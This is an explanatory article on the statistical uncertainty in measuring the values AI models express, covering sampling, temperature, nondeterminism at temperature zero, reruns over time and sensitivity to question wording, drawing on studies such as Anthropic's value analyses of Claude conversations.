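# Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty in measurements of the values AI models express

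## What a value frequency is and how it is measured

People ask chatbots many questions that have no single right answer, such as whether to take a job or what to say to an estranged brother. A model's reply to such a question favours some considerations over others, such as honesty over comfort. Researchers use "value" to mean a normative consideration that a model's response states or shows, without making any claim about the model's inner states. A value's frequency is the share of responses in which it appears. To measure it, researchers collect many responses and record which values appear in each.

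Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, found the value "helpfulness" in 23.4% of 308,210 conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. If they repeated the study, they might get 23.4% again, 23.1% or 30%, depending on which of its many conditions they held fixed.

### From a week of conversations to a percentage

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations that free and Pro users of Claude.ai had between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 91.0% of the sample.

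Many conversations leave little room for values, such as those about a chemical formula, where there is one correct answer. The team therefore had a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate each conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective to purely subjective, and kept those in the two most subjective levels. Under this filter, a request for advice on how to design an application is kept, while a request to debug a function is not. The filter kept 44.0% of the sample, or 308,210 conversations.

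Claude 3.5 Sonnet then served as the labelling model, the model that reads a conversation and records which values are present. It was instructed to look for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values, brought in considerations of its own, or redirected a request. It wrote each value in one to four words of its own, without a list to choose from, or wrote "none". In one published example, taken from a public collection of chats, a user wants shorter product titles for a shop that sells artificial decorations, and the labels are "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". For privacy, the team's software drops labels that occur in only one or a few conversations. The final data had 3,307 distinct values and an average of 4.0 value mentions per conversation.

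In the last step, the team sorted the 3,307 values into a hierarchy. An algorithm grouped labels with similar meanings, a language model named the groups, and the researchers edited the names by hand. The values fall into 266 clusters, which are grouped into 26 larger clusters and then into five top-level categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. The 23.4% figure is for the single label "helpfulness", at the bottom of the hierarchy, so it excludes conversations that the labelling model marked with "user enablement" but not with "helpfulness".

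Anthropic changed nearly all of these steps in its next large study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026). The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They sampled 309,815 conversations with subjective tasks, about 5,000 for each of the 60 pairings of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. According to *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study in The Decoder, the conversations date from two weeks in May 2026 and the labelling model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation, making about 105 million yes-or-no decisions. The fixed list keeps two conversations from being labelled differently merely because the model used different words for the same value, but it also makes the results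 depend on how the researchers drew up the list.

The 2026 study also went beyond frequencies. If people bring more legal questions to one model than to another, a raw count will show more caution in that model even when both would answer any given question alike. Anthropic therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, removing the variation that these three things predict. It then used a statistical technique called dimensionality reduction to find the main axes along which conversations still differed. There were four, each running between two groups of values: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution. Together they capture 15% of the variation, which according to The Decoder means 15% of what remained after the controls. A model's average position on an axis therefore summarises only a small part of its behaviour.

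### Putting the questions on purpose

Both studies depend on what people happened to ask and on private conversations that only the company can access. Huang and colleagues point out that their method cannot work before a model's release, because there are no user conversations to read yet. The alternative is for researchers to generate the conversations themselves.

A simulation starts from a scenario, a single test item that can be a survey question, a dilemma or an opening request. The researcher gives it to the tested model, whose expressed values the study measures. If the conversation has several turns, another model, the simulated user, plays the human. A labelling model reads the finished exchange and marks the values the tested model expressed, and a script counts the marks.

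Researchers carry out these steps in different ways. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that its researchers gave twelve models from several companies scenarios that force a choice between two of the 3,307 values. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numbers that models give when asked to rate themselves, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulated user to generate 100 ten-turn conversations per tested model. Gemini's instructions were to play a person discussing a set topic, write one to four sentences at a time, ask follow-up questions and never mention the simulation. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of tests for behaviour in different cultural settings, compared how well seven candidate models for the simulated user drew out the behaviour in question, in three-turn conversations with the same three tested models. For labelling, *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) has three models read each response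 once, and counts a behaviour with a yes-or-no label as present if at least two of them mark it.

In a simulation, the researcher can also give the model the same scenario again with no setting changed, which is not possible with a log of real conversations. A person who asked Claude about a job offer in February 2025 asked once and got one answer, so the log contains no second answer to compare it with. Each further answer in a simulation is called a repeat, and repeats show how much of a value frequency comes from the scenario and how much from chance in the model's output. The drawback is that someone has to choose the scenarios, and they may not resemble what users ask.

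### What the percentage is a percentage of

In the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, "helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of conversations, and practical values, the largest of the five groups, make up 31.4% of all value mentions, of which there were about 1.23 million. Because these percentages have different denominators, they don't show that practical values turn up only a little more often than helpfulness alone. The table gives several figures from the study. The second and third rows are calculated from the study's totals.

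| Counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with "helpfulness" | 308,210 subjective conversations | 23.4% |
| Conversations with "helpfulness" | All 700,000 sampled conversations | At least 10.3% |
| Mentions of "helpfulness" | All value mentions | About 5.9% |
| Mentions of any practical value | All value mentions | 31.4% |
| Conversations with "professionalism" from Claude | Conversations in which the user expressed "professionalism" | 69.1% |

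The 10.3% is a minimum because the labelling model never read the conversations that the filter removed. Across all subjective conversations, the figure for "professionalism" is 22.9%, so the last row shows how much a condition on the user's side can change a figure.

A single label occurs at most once per conversation, so dividing its share of conversations by 4.0, the average number of mentions per conversation, gives its share of mentions. The conversation shares of the five most common values add up to 94.6%, and a quarter of that is close to the "nearly 24%" of all mentions that the team reports for the five together. A group's share of mentions cannot be converted to a share of conversations in the same way, because one conversation can contain several labels from the group. Practical values make up 31.4% of mentions, or about 1.26 per conversation, but the published totals do not show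 whether those mentions are spread across almost all conversations or concentrated in far fewer. From here on, a value frequency is a share of conversations or answers unless another denominator is named.

### Five statistical terms

The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including the population it refers to. The estimand behind the 23.4% is roughly the share of subjective conversations for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a particular prompt, writes the label "helpfulness". The conversations are those from one week of February 2025 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai that Claude 3.5 Haiku rates as subjective. This is much narrower than "how often Claude is helpful", and a second study might change any part of it.

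The wording of the prompt alone can change a value frequency substantially. Huang and colleagues had the labelling model look for users' values under two instructions. When asked to list only values that users stated explicitly, it found some in 45.1% of conversations. When asked to judge how Claude responded to values that users expressed or strongly implied, it found such values in 64.3%. The figures differ because they estimate different quantities, not because either is wrong.

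An ordinary random sample and equal draws from each language also give different frequencies. Suppose a value appears in 40% of Hindi conversations and 20% of English ones, and English has nine times the traffic. The frequency is 22% across the traffic and 30% across equal draws from the two languages. A researcher who wants to know what a typical user encounters needs the 22% figure. Equal draws are suited to comparing languages, which was their purpose in 2026.

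Variance is the average squared distance of individual results from their mean. For a value marked 1 when present and 0 when absent, with frequency *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so a frequency of 23.4% has a variance of 0.234 × 0.766, or about 0.18. This variance can come from differences between scenarios or from differences among repeated answers to the same scenario. For example, a model might answer two scenarios ten times each and show a value in half of the answers overall. If it shows the value in all ten answers to one scenario and in none to the other, all the variance is between scenarios. If it shows the value in five of the ten answers to each, all the variance is within scenarios. More repeats would add information only in the second case.

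The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over hypothetical repetitions of the study. When the conversations are independent draws, it is the square root of the ratio of the variance to the number of conversations. For a frequency of 23.4%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 100 conversations and 0.08 percentage points with 308,210.

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For large samples, it extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. This gives about 15% to 32% for 100 conversations, and 23.25% to 23.55% for the full sample. *CuBEs* provides a real example with few observations. Annotators preferred the scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 32 of 40 paired comparisons (80.0%), and the 95% interval is 65.2% to 89.5%.

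Bias is the distance between the average over those imagined repetitions and the true value. Suppose that helpfulness is present in 20% of conversations, and that the labelling model finds every case but also marks one in twenty of the remaining conversations by mistake. Every repetition of the study will then report about 24%. A larger sample will narrow the interval but leave it centred near 24%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a Claude model may be biased in this way, tending to find helpfulness in Claude's replies because its training stressed helpfulness.

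With these terms, we can partly answer the question about 23.4%, 23.1% and 30%. If the conversations can be treated as independent, another random sample of the same size from the same week, put through the same steps, would give a result within about 0.2 points of the original 23.4% 19 times out of 20. A result of 23.1% would therefore be mildly surprising, and a result of 30% would mean that something other than the sample had changed.

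### Three meanings of "the same result"

People who say that a finding "reproduces" may mean that the same team gets the same number again, that another team gets it with the same method, or that the finding holds when someone measures it differently. A finding can reproduce in one of these senses but not in another.

The 2025 paper offers a small piece of evidence about what happens when the same team repeats its measurement. Huang and colleagues drew a further sample of 1.5 million conversations between 27 February and 6 March and ran the same kind of subjectivity filter. It kept 42.8% of the conversations, compared with 44.0% the week before. With samples this large, the 1.2-point gap is about 17 times the standard error of the difference, so chance in sampling cannot explain it. The users' requests may have changed, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet by then, which may have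 changed the replies. The filter's pass rate is not a value frequency, but the study computes every value frequency from the conversations that pass. If that set of conversations changes within a fortnight, an interval of 0.15 points either way describes only one week's traffic.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the count on their own, because Anthropic published the prompts, the hierarchy and the frequencies but cannot publish the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the nearest thing to outside access, a 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote a set of questions for Claude to answer about some 250,000 conversations. Each run drew a fresh sample from April and May 2026, and the researchers received only cluster descriptions and tallies. The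 groups studied their own questions and did not recount values, but the same arrangement could support a recount. Simulations are much easier for outsiders to rerun, since anyone with the scenarios, the prompts and access to the models can do it for as long as the companies keep those models available.

Whether a finding survives a change of method is the hardest of the three to test, because methods tend to differ in many respects at once. The two Anthropic studies tested different models and used different labelling models, lists of values and sampling plans, so no one could trace a difference in a value's frequency to any one of these changes. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post by Tim on the Alignment Forum, is a more controlled attempt. Tim used a public set of 43,960 single-turn questions, each of which lets a model favour one of two values. From the values the models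 favoured, he computed a strength for every value in each model, much as chess ratings are computed from game results. He then checked the rankings against simulated conversations of several turns, using 20 pairs of values and four samples per pair.

Within each of four models, the higher-ranked value won in the conversations more often than expected by chance. Predictions about how two models would differ held for some pairs of models but not others. The test favored agreement because Tim had picked value pairs for which the rankings predicted large gaps, and models whose choices the rankings already predicted well. Agreement is probably weaker where the predicted gaps are smaller.

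## Repeating a run with nothing changed

The simplest check on a value frequency is to run the same scenarios through the same models again and see how much the figure changes. The spread between these reruns is a baseline for judging other differences. If a model's score moves by two points when nothing has changed, that variation is enough to explain a two-point gap between two models or between two wordings of a question.

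### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. These draws are the obvious reason the same prompt can produce an answer that stresses honesty one time and kindness the next.

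The temperature is a setting that controls how much the draws vary. If token *i* has the score *y*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is exp(*y*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*y*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores and so favours the token with the highest score. For example, a model asked whether to tell a friend a painful truth might have only two plausible first tokens. At temperature 1, the one that leads to an honest answer has a probability of 60%, and the one that leads to a comforting answer has 40%. The first token's probability rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and to 88% at 0.2. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so at that setting the software always takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding, which gives the honest opening a probability of 100%.

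### What still varies at temperature zero

Repeated runs often produce different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws and so should give identical output. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15% between runs. On the European history task, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o produced the same text in all ten runs for 9.1% of the questions and the same final answer for 81.2%.

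Those models are old, but the cause does not depend on a model's age. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to the arithmetic on the servers. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model performs a vast number of such additions for every token.

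The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. In a large batch, each core of the chip can compute a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the rounding. Users cannot see how many other people are sending requests, so the change looks random to them.

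Thinking Machines found that a typical model's calculations don't depend on the order in which the chip's parallel threads finish. That order can change from run to run, and many engineers had blamed it for differing results. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same numbers each time, and the results changed only when the batch size did.

A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two greedy runs that diverge at such a point. In one, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" is ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The runs therefore produce different words, and the rest of the answer can differ too, because the model computes every later score from the text so far.

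Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

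Models that write out long workings before they answer have more chances to reach a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, compared with 1.71 for an ordinary model of the same size. Both models used a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, which round far less, the spread vanished for both. They recommend several sampled runs when computing resources allow, and 32-bit numbers for those who rely on a single greedy run.

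People who test a commercial model over the internet cannot choose the number format or the routines. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) lists two later methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, for reducing the variation at its source. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a correction that takes little computation and brings the outputs of different number formats closer together, but does not guarantee that they match. Researchers studying a commercial model's values should therefore expect some variation at any temperature and measure it.

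### How often the answers change

A change of wording affects a value frequency only if it changes a label. "Queens" and "New York City" would get the same labels, but advice to confess would be labeled differently from advice to stay silent.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each query five times at temperature 0.2. Both models were highly consistent on mathematics, but over half of the queries received inconsistent answers on a subjective task, guessing which emoji goes with a tweet. The emoji task has a recorded correct answer and does not require weighing one value against another, so the result bears on values only indirectly.

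They measure consistency as the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If three of five runs give the same answer, consistency is 0.6. With five runs, it can range from 0.2 to 1. On the emoji task, average consistency exceeded average accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. Both models therefore often repeated the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs does not show that an answer is right.

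"Over half" also makes the answers seem less consistent than they are, because one different answer in five runs is enough to make a query count as inconsistent. A model that gives its preferred answer 87% of the time will give it in all five runs about half the time, and in all ten runs about a quarter of the time. The share of inconsistent queries therefore grows with the number of runs, so it can't be compared between studies that used different numbers of runs.

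Moral questions provide more direct evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged each dilemma three times at temperature 0.4, choosing among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was. The table shows how often a model's three verdicts on a dilemma were not all the same.

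| Model | Dilemmas with differing verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% |

A further test with 15 answers to each of 200 dilemmas put the models in the same order.

These percentages describe single dilemmas, and the frequency of a verdict over the whole set varies much less between runs. If a verdict has probability *p* in each run, the chance that three independent runs disagree on whether it occurs is 1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³, which simplifies to 3*p*(1 − *p*). Since *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance within one dilemma, dividing the share of non-unanimous dilemmas by three gives the average within-dilemma variance. (With two runs, the divisor is two.) For DeepSeek V3 this variance is at most 0.134/3, or 0.045, and it may be lower for a given verdict because some changes are between two other verdicts. This adds a standard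 error of at most √(0.045/2,939), or 0.4 percentage points, to a verdict's frequency over all 2,939 dilemmas. More than one dilemma in eight received differing verdicts, but a second run on the same dilemmas would typically shift the share of any one verdict by only about half a percentage point.

The spread is wider on rating scales. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about moral responsibility in healthcare ten times per condition. The share of answers that matched the model's most common rating had a median between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. A model answering at random on a five-point scale would average about 38% over ten answers, because the most common rating is chosen after seeing the answers. The study's chance level of 20% is therefore too low, but the medians are still well above 38%.

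Stability also depends on the subject and the type of task. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred value preferences from ten long answers at temperature 0.9 and found them more stable on everyday dilemmas than on opinion questions about topics such as crime and technology. When *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models sort statements ten times at temperature zero, the correlation between repeats was 1.000 for Qwen3-32B but only 0.473 for GPT-5.1. Because results vary this much, a study needs to run its own repeats, with the model and scenarios it is testing, and cannot rely on a figure from elsewhere.

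### Which temperature to test at

A study of what users encounter should test the model at the temperature the product uses. If the company does not publish that temperature, the API default may be the closest available substitute, and researchers should report the substitution.

Running a model at temperature zero measures how often a value appears when the model always picks the top-scoring token, not how often it appears at the deployed temperature. Suppose that at the deployed temperature a model recommends caution in 30% of its answers to every scenario, and that a single token determines whether each answer does so. At temperature zero the model will never recommend caution, and every repeat will give a frequency of 0%. These errors can cancel out across scenarios. If half the scenarios have a 30% chance of caution and half have a 70% chance, temperature zero changes these to 0% and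 100%, so the overall frequency of 50% is correct even though the figure for every scenario is wrong.

This kind of cancellation may explain why temperature often has little effect on averages. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no statistically significant difference between temperature zero and the vendors' recommended settings for any of eleven models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), which estimates how strongly models prefer some outcomes to others, average preferences at different temperatures correlated above 0.99 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The number of answers per prompt made more difference than temperature.

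*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) tested models playing survey respondents at three temperatures. The overall distribution of scores was almost the same at all three, while individual simulated respondents' scores at the lowest and highest temperatures correlated between 0.84 and 0.97 with their scores at the middle one.

A high correlation between runs shows that scores keep their relative positions, but all the scores could rise together without lowering the correlation, and a value frequency would then be wrong. These studies also use survey items and structured choices, whereas an early difference has more room to grow in an open conversation of several turns.

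Temperature zero is attractive because it makes results look tidy, but it does this by hiding the spread. It also leaves every bias in place, including any caused by a misleading question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) stresses that repeats are still necessary at this setting. Temperature zero is more useful as a diagnostic tool, for reducing variation in one part of a study while the researcher examines another.

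### Finding the stage that varies

When a rerun gives a different frequency, the change may have entered at any of several stages. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of statistical methods for testing AI, lists sampling, hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure. The way to tell such sources apart is to freeze every stage but one, rerun, record the spread and move to the next stage. For a simulated conversation, it works like this:

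1. Run the whole study several times on the same scenarios and record the frequency each time. This gives the total spread.
2. Save the conversations from one run and rerun only the labelling model on them. Any movement now comes from labelling, which has its own section below.
3. Cut each saved conversation just before the tested model's last answer, and have the model write that answer again several times. This shows the variation in the tested model when the conversation so far is fixed.
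4. Return to the opening requests and let the simulated user write afresh as well. The additional spread comes from the simulated user and from the way the two models react to each other.
5. Draw a new set of scenarios.

Replaying the old messages from the start in step 3 would be a mistake, because the simulated user's second message responds to the tested model's first answer. If that answer changes, the conversation may stop making sense.

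New answers need new labels, so steps 3 and 4 also include labelling variation. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add, and the researcher can subtract the labelling variance from the total. Suppose the frequency has a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the whole study is rerun and 0.8 points when only the labelling is repeated. The other stages then account for √(2.0² − 0.8²), or about 1.8 points. Even perfectly repeatable labels would reduce the spread by less than a tenth, so it makes more sense to work on the other stages.

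A standard deviation estimated from a few reruns is imprecise. With five reruns and normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Researchers can learn much more from the same runs by saving the label for every scenario and counting how many labels changed, as in the calculation for the Reddit dilemmas. The section on planning covers how many repeats to run.

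Work on temperature zero offers examples of this method. Atil and colleagues suspected that the hosting services caused the variation, so they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, and the variation disappeared. Thinking Machines kept the model and the prompt the same and changed only the routines that do the arithmetic.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns about response caching, in which a service stores its answer to a query and returns the same text when the query is repeated. The researcher then counts one answer several times and concludes that the model is stable. Long answers that match word for word at a temperature well above zero are a reason to check for caching.

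### Rerunning a study months later

A result can change over time even when the researcher changes nothing. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever makes a runaway trolley kill one person instead of five. He used the same dated version of the model, prompt and default settings. GPT-4o answered "Yes" 41.5% of the time in the original study, in 30.3% of 1,000 requests on 5 March 2026, and in 14% of 100 requests nine days later.

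The gap between the two March runs is more than four times its standard error, so chance in sampling is a poor explanation. Answers were stable within each session. The 95% interval from the first session runs from about 27.5% to 33.1%, which excludes both other results. A thousand requests sent on one afternoon give a very precise estimate for that afternoon, but describing the model over a longer period requires repeats spread over days or weeks.

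Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the service around the model. The share of outright refusals rose from 1.7% in the original study to 13.7% on 5 March and 21% on 14 March, which fits this idea. He could not check, because he had not saved the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. He advises others to log it for every response.

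He could not repeat the other half of the original study because it had tested o1-mini, which OpenAI has since retired. He used o3-mini instead, as the closest successor. Because o3-mini is a different model, a different result from it would not refute the original finding. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases within one model family had different value profiles, and they call the model version essential metadata for any study of values.

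Retiring a labelling model causes a problem that is harder to notice. If a team labels this year's conversations with a new labelling model and compares the results with last year's frequencies, a difference between the two labelling models can look like a change in the tested model. To detect this, the team can also label last year's conversations with the new labelling model, preferably while the old one is still available, and compare the two on the same material.

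Relabeling requires the old conversations. Researchers can keep simulated conversations as long as they like, but if a company deletes its users' conversations after a set period, even its own team cannot relabel them.

A later rerun is possible only if the researchers save the following at the time:

- the exact version of the tested model, the simulated user and the labelling model, with any configuration code that the service returns
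- the date and time of every request
- the temperature, the random seed and all other settings, including those left at their defaults
- the full text of every prompt, the scenarios and the list of values
- every answer in its original form, including refusals and failed requests, with the number of its scenario and repeat
- every label for every answer, and not only the totals
- the code that filters, labels and counts
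- for a model on the researchers' own machines, the model files, the number format, the software versions, the type and number of chips, and the batch size

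## Changing the wording, the scenario or the simulated user

Rerunning a test unchanged does not show how much the result depends on choices the researchers made beforehand, such as the wording of each question, the order of the answer options and the instructions for the simulated user. Another researcher would have chosen differently. A model can give one answer all ten times it is asked a question and the opposite answer all ten times it is asked a paraphrase, so each set of repeats would look perfectly stable even though the answer depends on the wording.

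### Sorting the same statements under different wordings

*Beyond Value Benchmarks*, the study that had models sort moral statements ten times, measured both kinds of variation. It used the Q-sort, a method from psychology in which a person places statements in columns from highest to lowest priority. Each column has a fixed number of places, so moving one statement up means moving another down. The study used 140 statements and nine columns, scored from +4 to −4, with eight places in each outer column and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people sorted the statements by hand. Twelve models each wrote out a full ranking, and a script cut it into columns of the same sizes.

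Each sort gives a profile, the list of 140 scores. The researchers also used a model's repeated sorts to build what they call a geometry, a three-dimensional map that places two statements close together if their scores rise and fall together from run to run. They compared this map with one built from the human sorts, using two measures of similarity that both range from −1 to 1.

These resemblance scores depended little on the number of repeats. With only three of a model's ten runs, the median standard deviation was 0.029 on one measure and 0.026 on the other. With five runs, it was 0.026 and 0.020. For comparison, scores on the first measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 across models and temperatures.

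Wording made much more difference. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 paraphrased prompts, ran each one three times, and averaged the profiles for each prompt. The averages for different paraphrases correlated at only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at temperature 0.7. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between repeats, because single runs with the same prompt correlated at only 0.484 and 0.487. But averaging reduces that variation. If single runs correlate at *r*, two averages of three runs should correlate at about 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*), which is 0.74 here. The observed correlations are far lower, so the wording probably accounts for most of the disagreement. However, the check covers only GPT-5.1, whose sorts were the least repeatable of the twelve models.

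A further weakness is that the geometry comes from differences between runs, so a model whose answers never vary has none. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B gave the same answers in every run at both temperatures, as did Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature 0. The study calls these cases degenerate and leaves their scores undefined, because there is no geometry to compare with the human one.

Too few repeats cause the same problem. Three runs can differ from their average in at most two independent directions, so a three-dimensional map needs more than three runs. The study therefore reports no geometry for its paraphrase check, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that three runs already give fairly stable geometry.

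If a model recommends caution in all ten repeats of a scenario, its measured frequency of recommending caution in that scenario is 100%. But the agreement between repeats is no evidence of what the model would do if the scenario were worded differently.

### Surveys and forced choices

Two papers from 2024 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how far models' answers depend on the way researchers ask. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They ran all their tests at temperature 0. When they listed the options without insisting on a choice, even the most compliant of ten models picked one for only about three quarters of the propositions. Earlier researchers had usually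 added an instruction that forced a choice.

Röttger and colleagues then forced the models to choose, and tried ten near-identical openings on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, but a change of wording could move a model further within that quarter than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

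In a further test, the models were told to write free text, such as a blog post, and take a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never from disagreement to agreement. Because the shift went in only one direction, it is a bias between the two formats, and averaging over more multiple-choice wordings would not remove it.

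Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found much more stability. They wrote roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open formats. Their inconsistency score is 0 when answers do not change and 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as human participants, or more so. Across related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people 0.29.

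Scores vary widely between topics, which the averages don't show. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Some inconsistency between related questions is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia immoral and still want it to be legal. But a single overall consistency figure will understate the inconsistency on the contested topics that value studies tend to choose.

Later work separates changes to the question from changes to the layout. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral attitudes in people. They rephrased every item and had 150 Americans answer both versions to measure how often people change their answers. Most models changed their answers at rates within the human range.

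Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least 75% of answers unchanged for most models. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism test stayed the same, and 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's on the racism test. Choosing at random among five options would leave about 20% unchanged. Jung and colleagues used each model's default temperature, so some answers would have changed without any edit. The number of changed answers is much easier to interpret alongside the number that change when the same prompt is repeated.

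Changes of layout can shift the answers of large models too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 international opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or with the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. That is only about a third of one step on a four-point scale, but claims that a model resembles Germany more than Brazil rely on differences of that size.

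Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. Repeating either version more times would have made its result look more certain without revealing that the two scales gave different results.

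Translating the questions also changes the answers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. The answers varied with the language but stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's values than asking in that country's language did. A model's answers in Turkish are therefore a poor guide to the values of people in Turkey, though they do show what a Turkish-speaking user would see.

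### Why the findings differ

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrases on one small model and on GPT-3.5, while the reassuring result from Moore and colleagues applies to large models. In the study by Jung and colleagues, the models that fell below the human range on rephrased items were mostly small. Size cannot explain all of it, because Khan and colleagues tested leading models of their time and the Q-sort check used GPT-5.1.

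The effect of wording also depends on the type of task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of the prompt for each of four tasks and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient was 9.3% for a questionnaire in which models describe their own values, but only 1.7% to 2.5% for three tasks in which they make decisions or choose between values in a concrete situation. This may be because a concrete situation leaves less for the model to fill in than an abstract statement does.

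Rewording hardly changes some outcomes. Tim took requests that models sometimes refuse and reworded them to appeal to values each model ranked highly. The refusal rate generally did not change. The experiment started from only ten handwritten questions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The studies also define consistency differently. Moore and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each option. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 50% under every wording therefore counts as perfectly consistent, even though two answers drawn from it will disagree half the time. The comparison with human participants favours the models, because each person gave a single answer to each question and any wavering counted against them.

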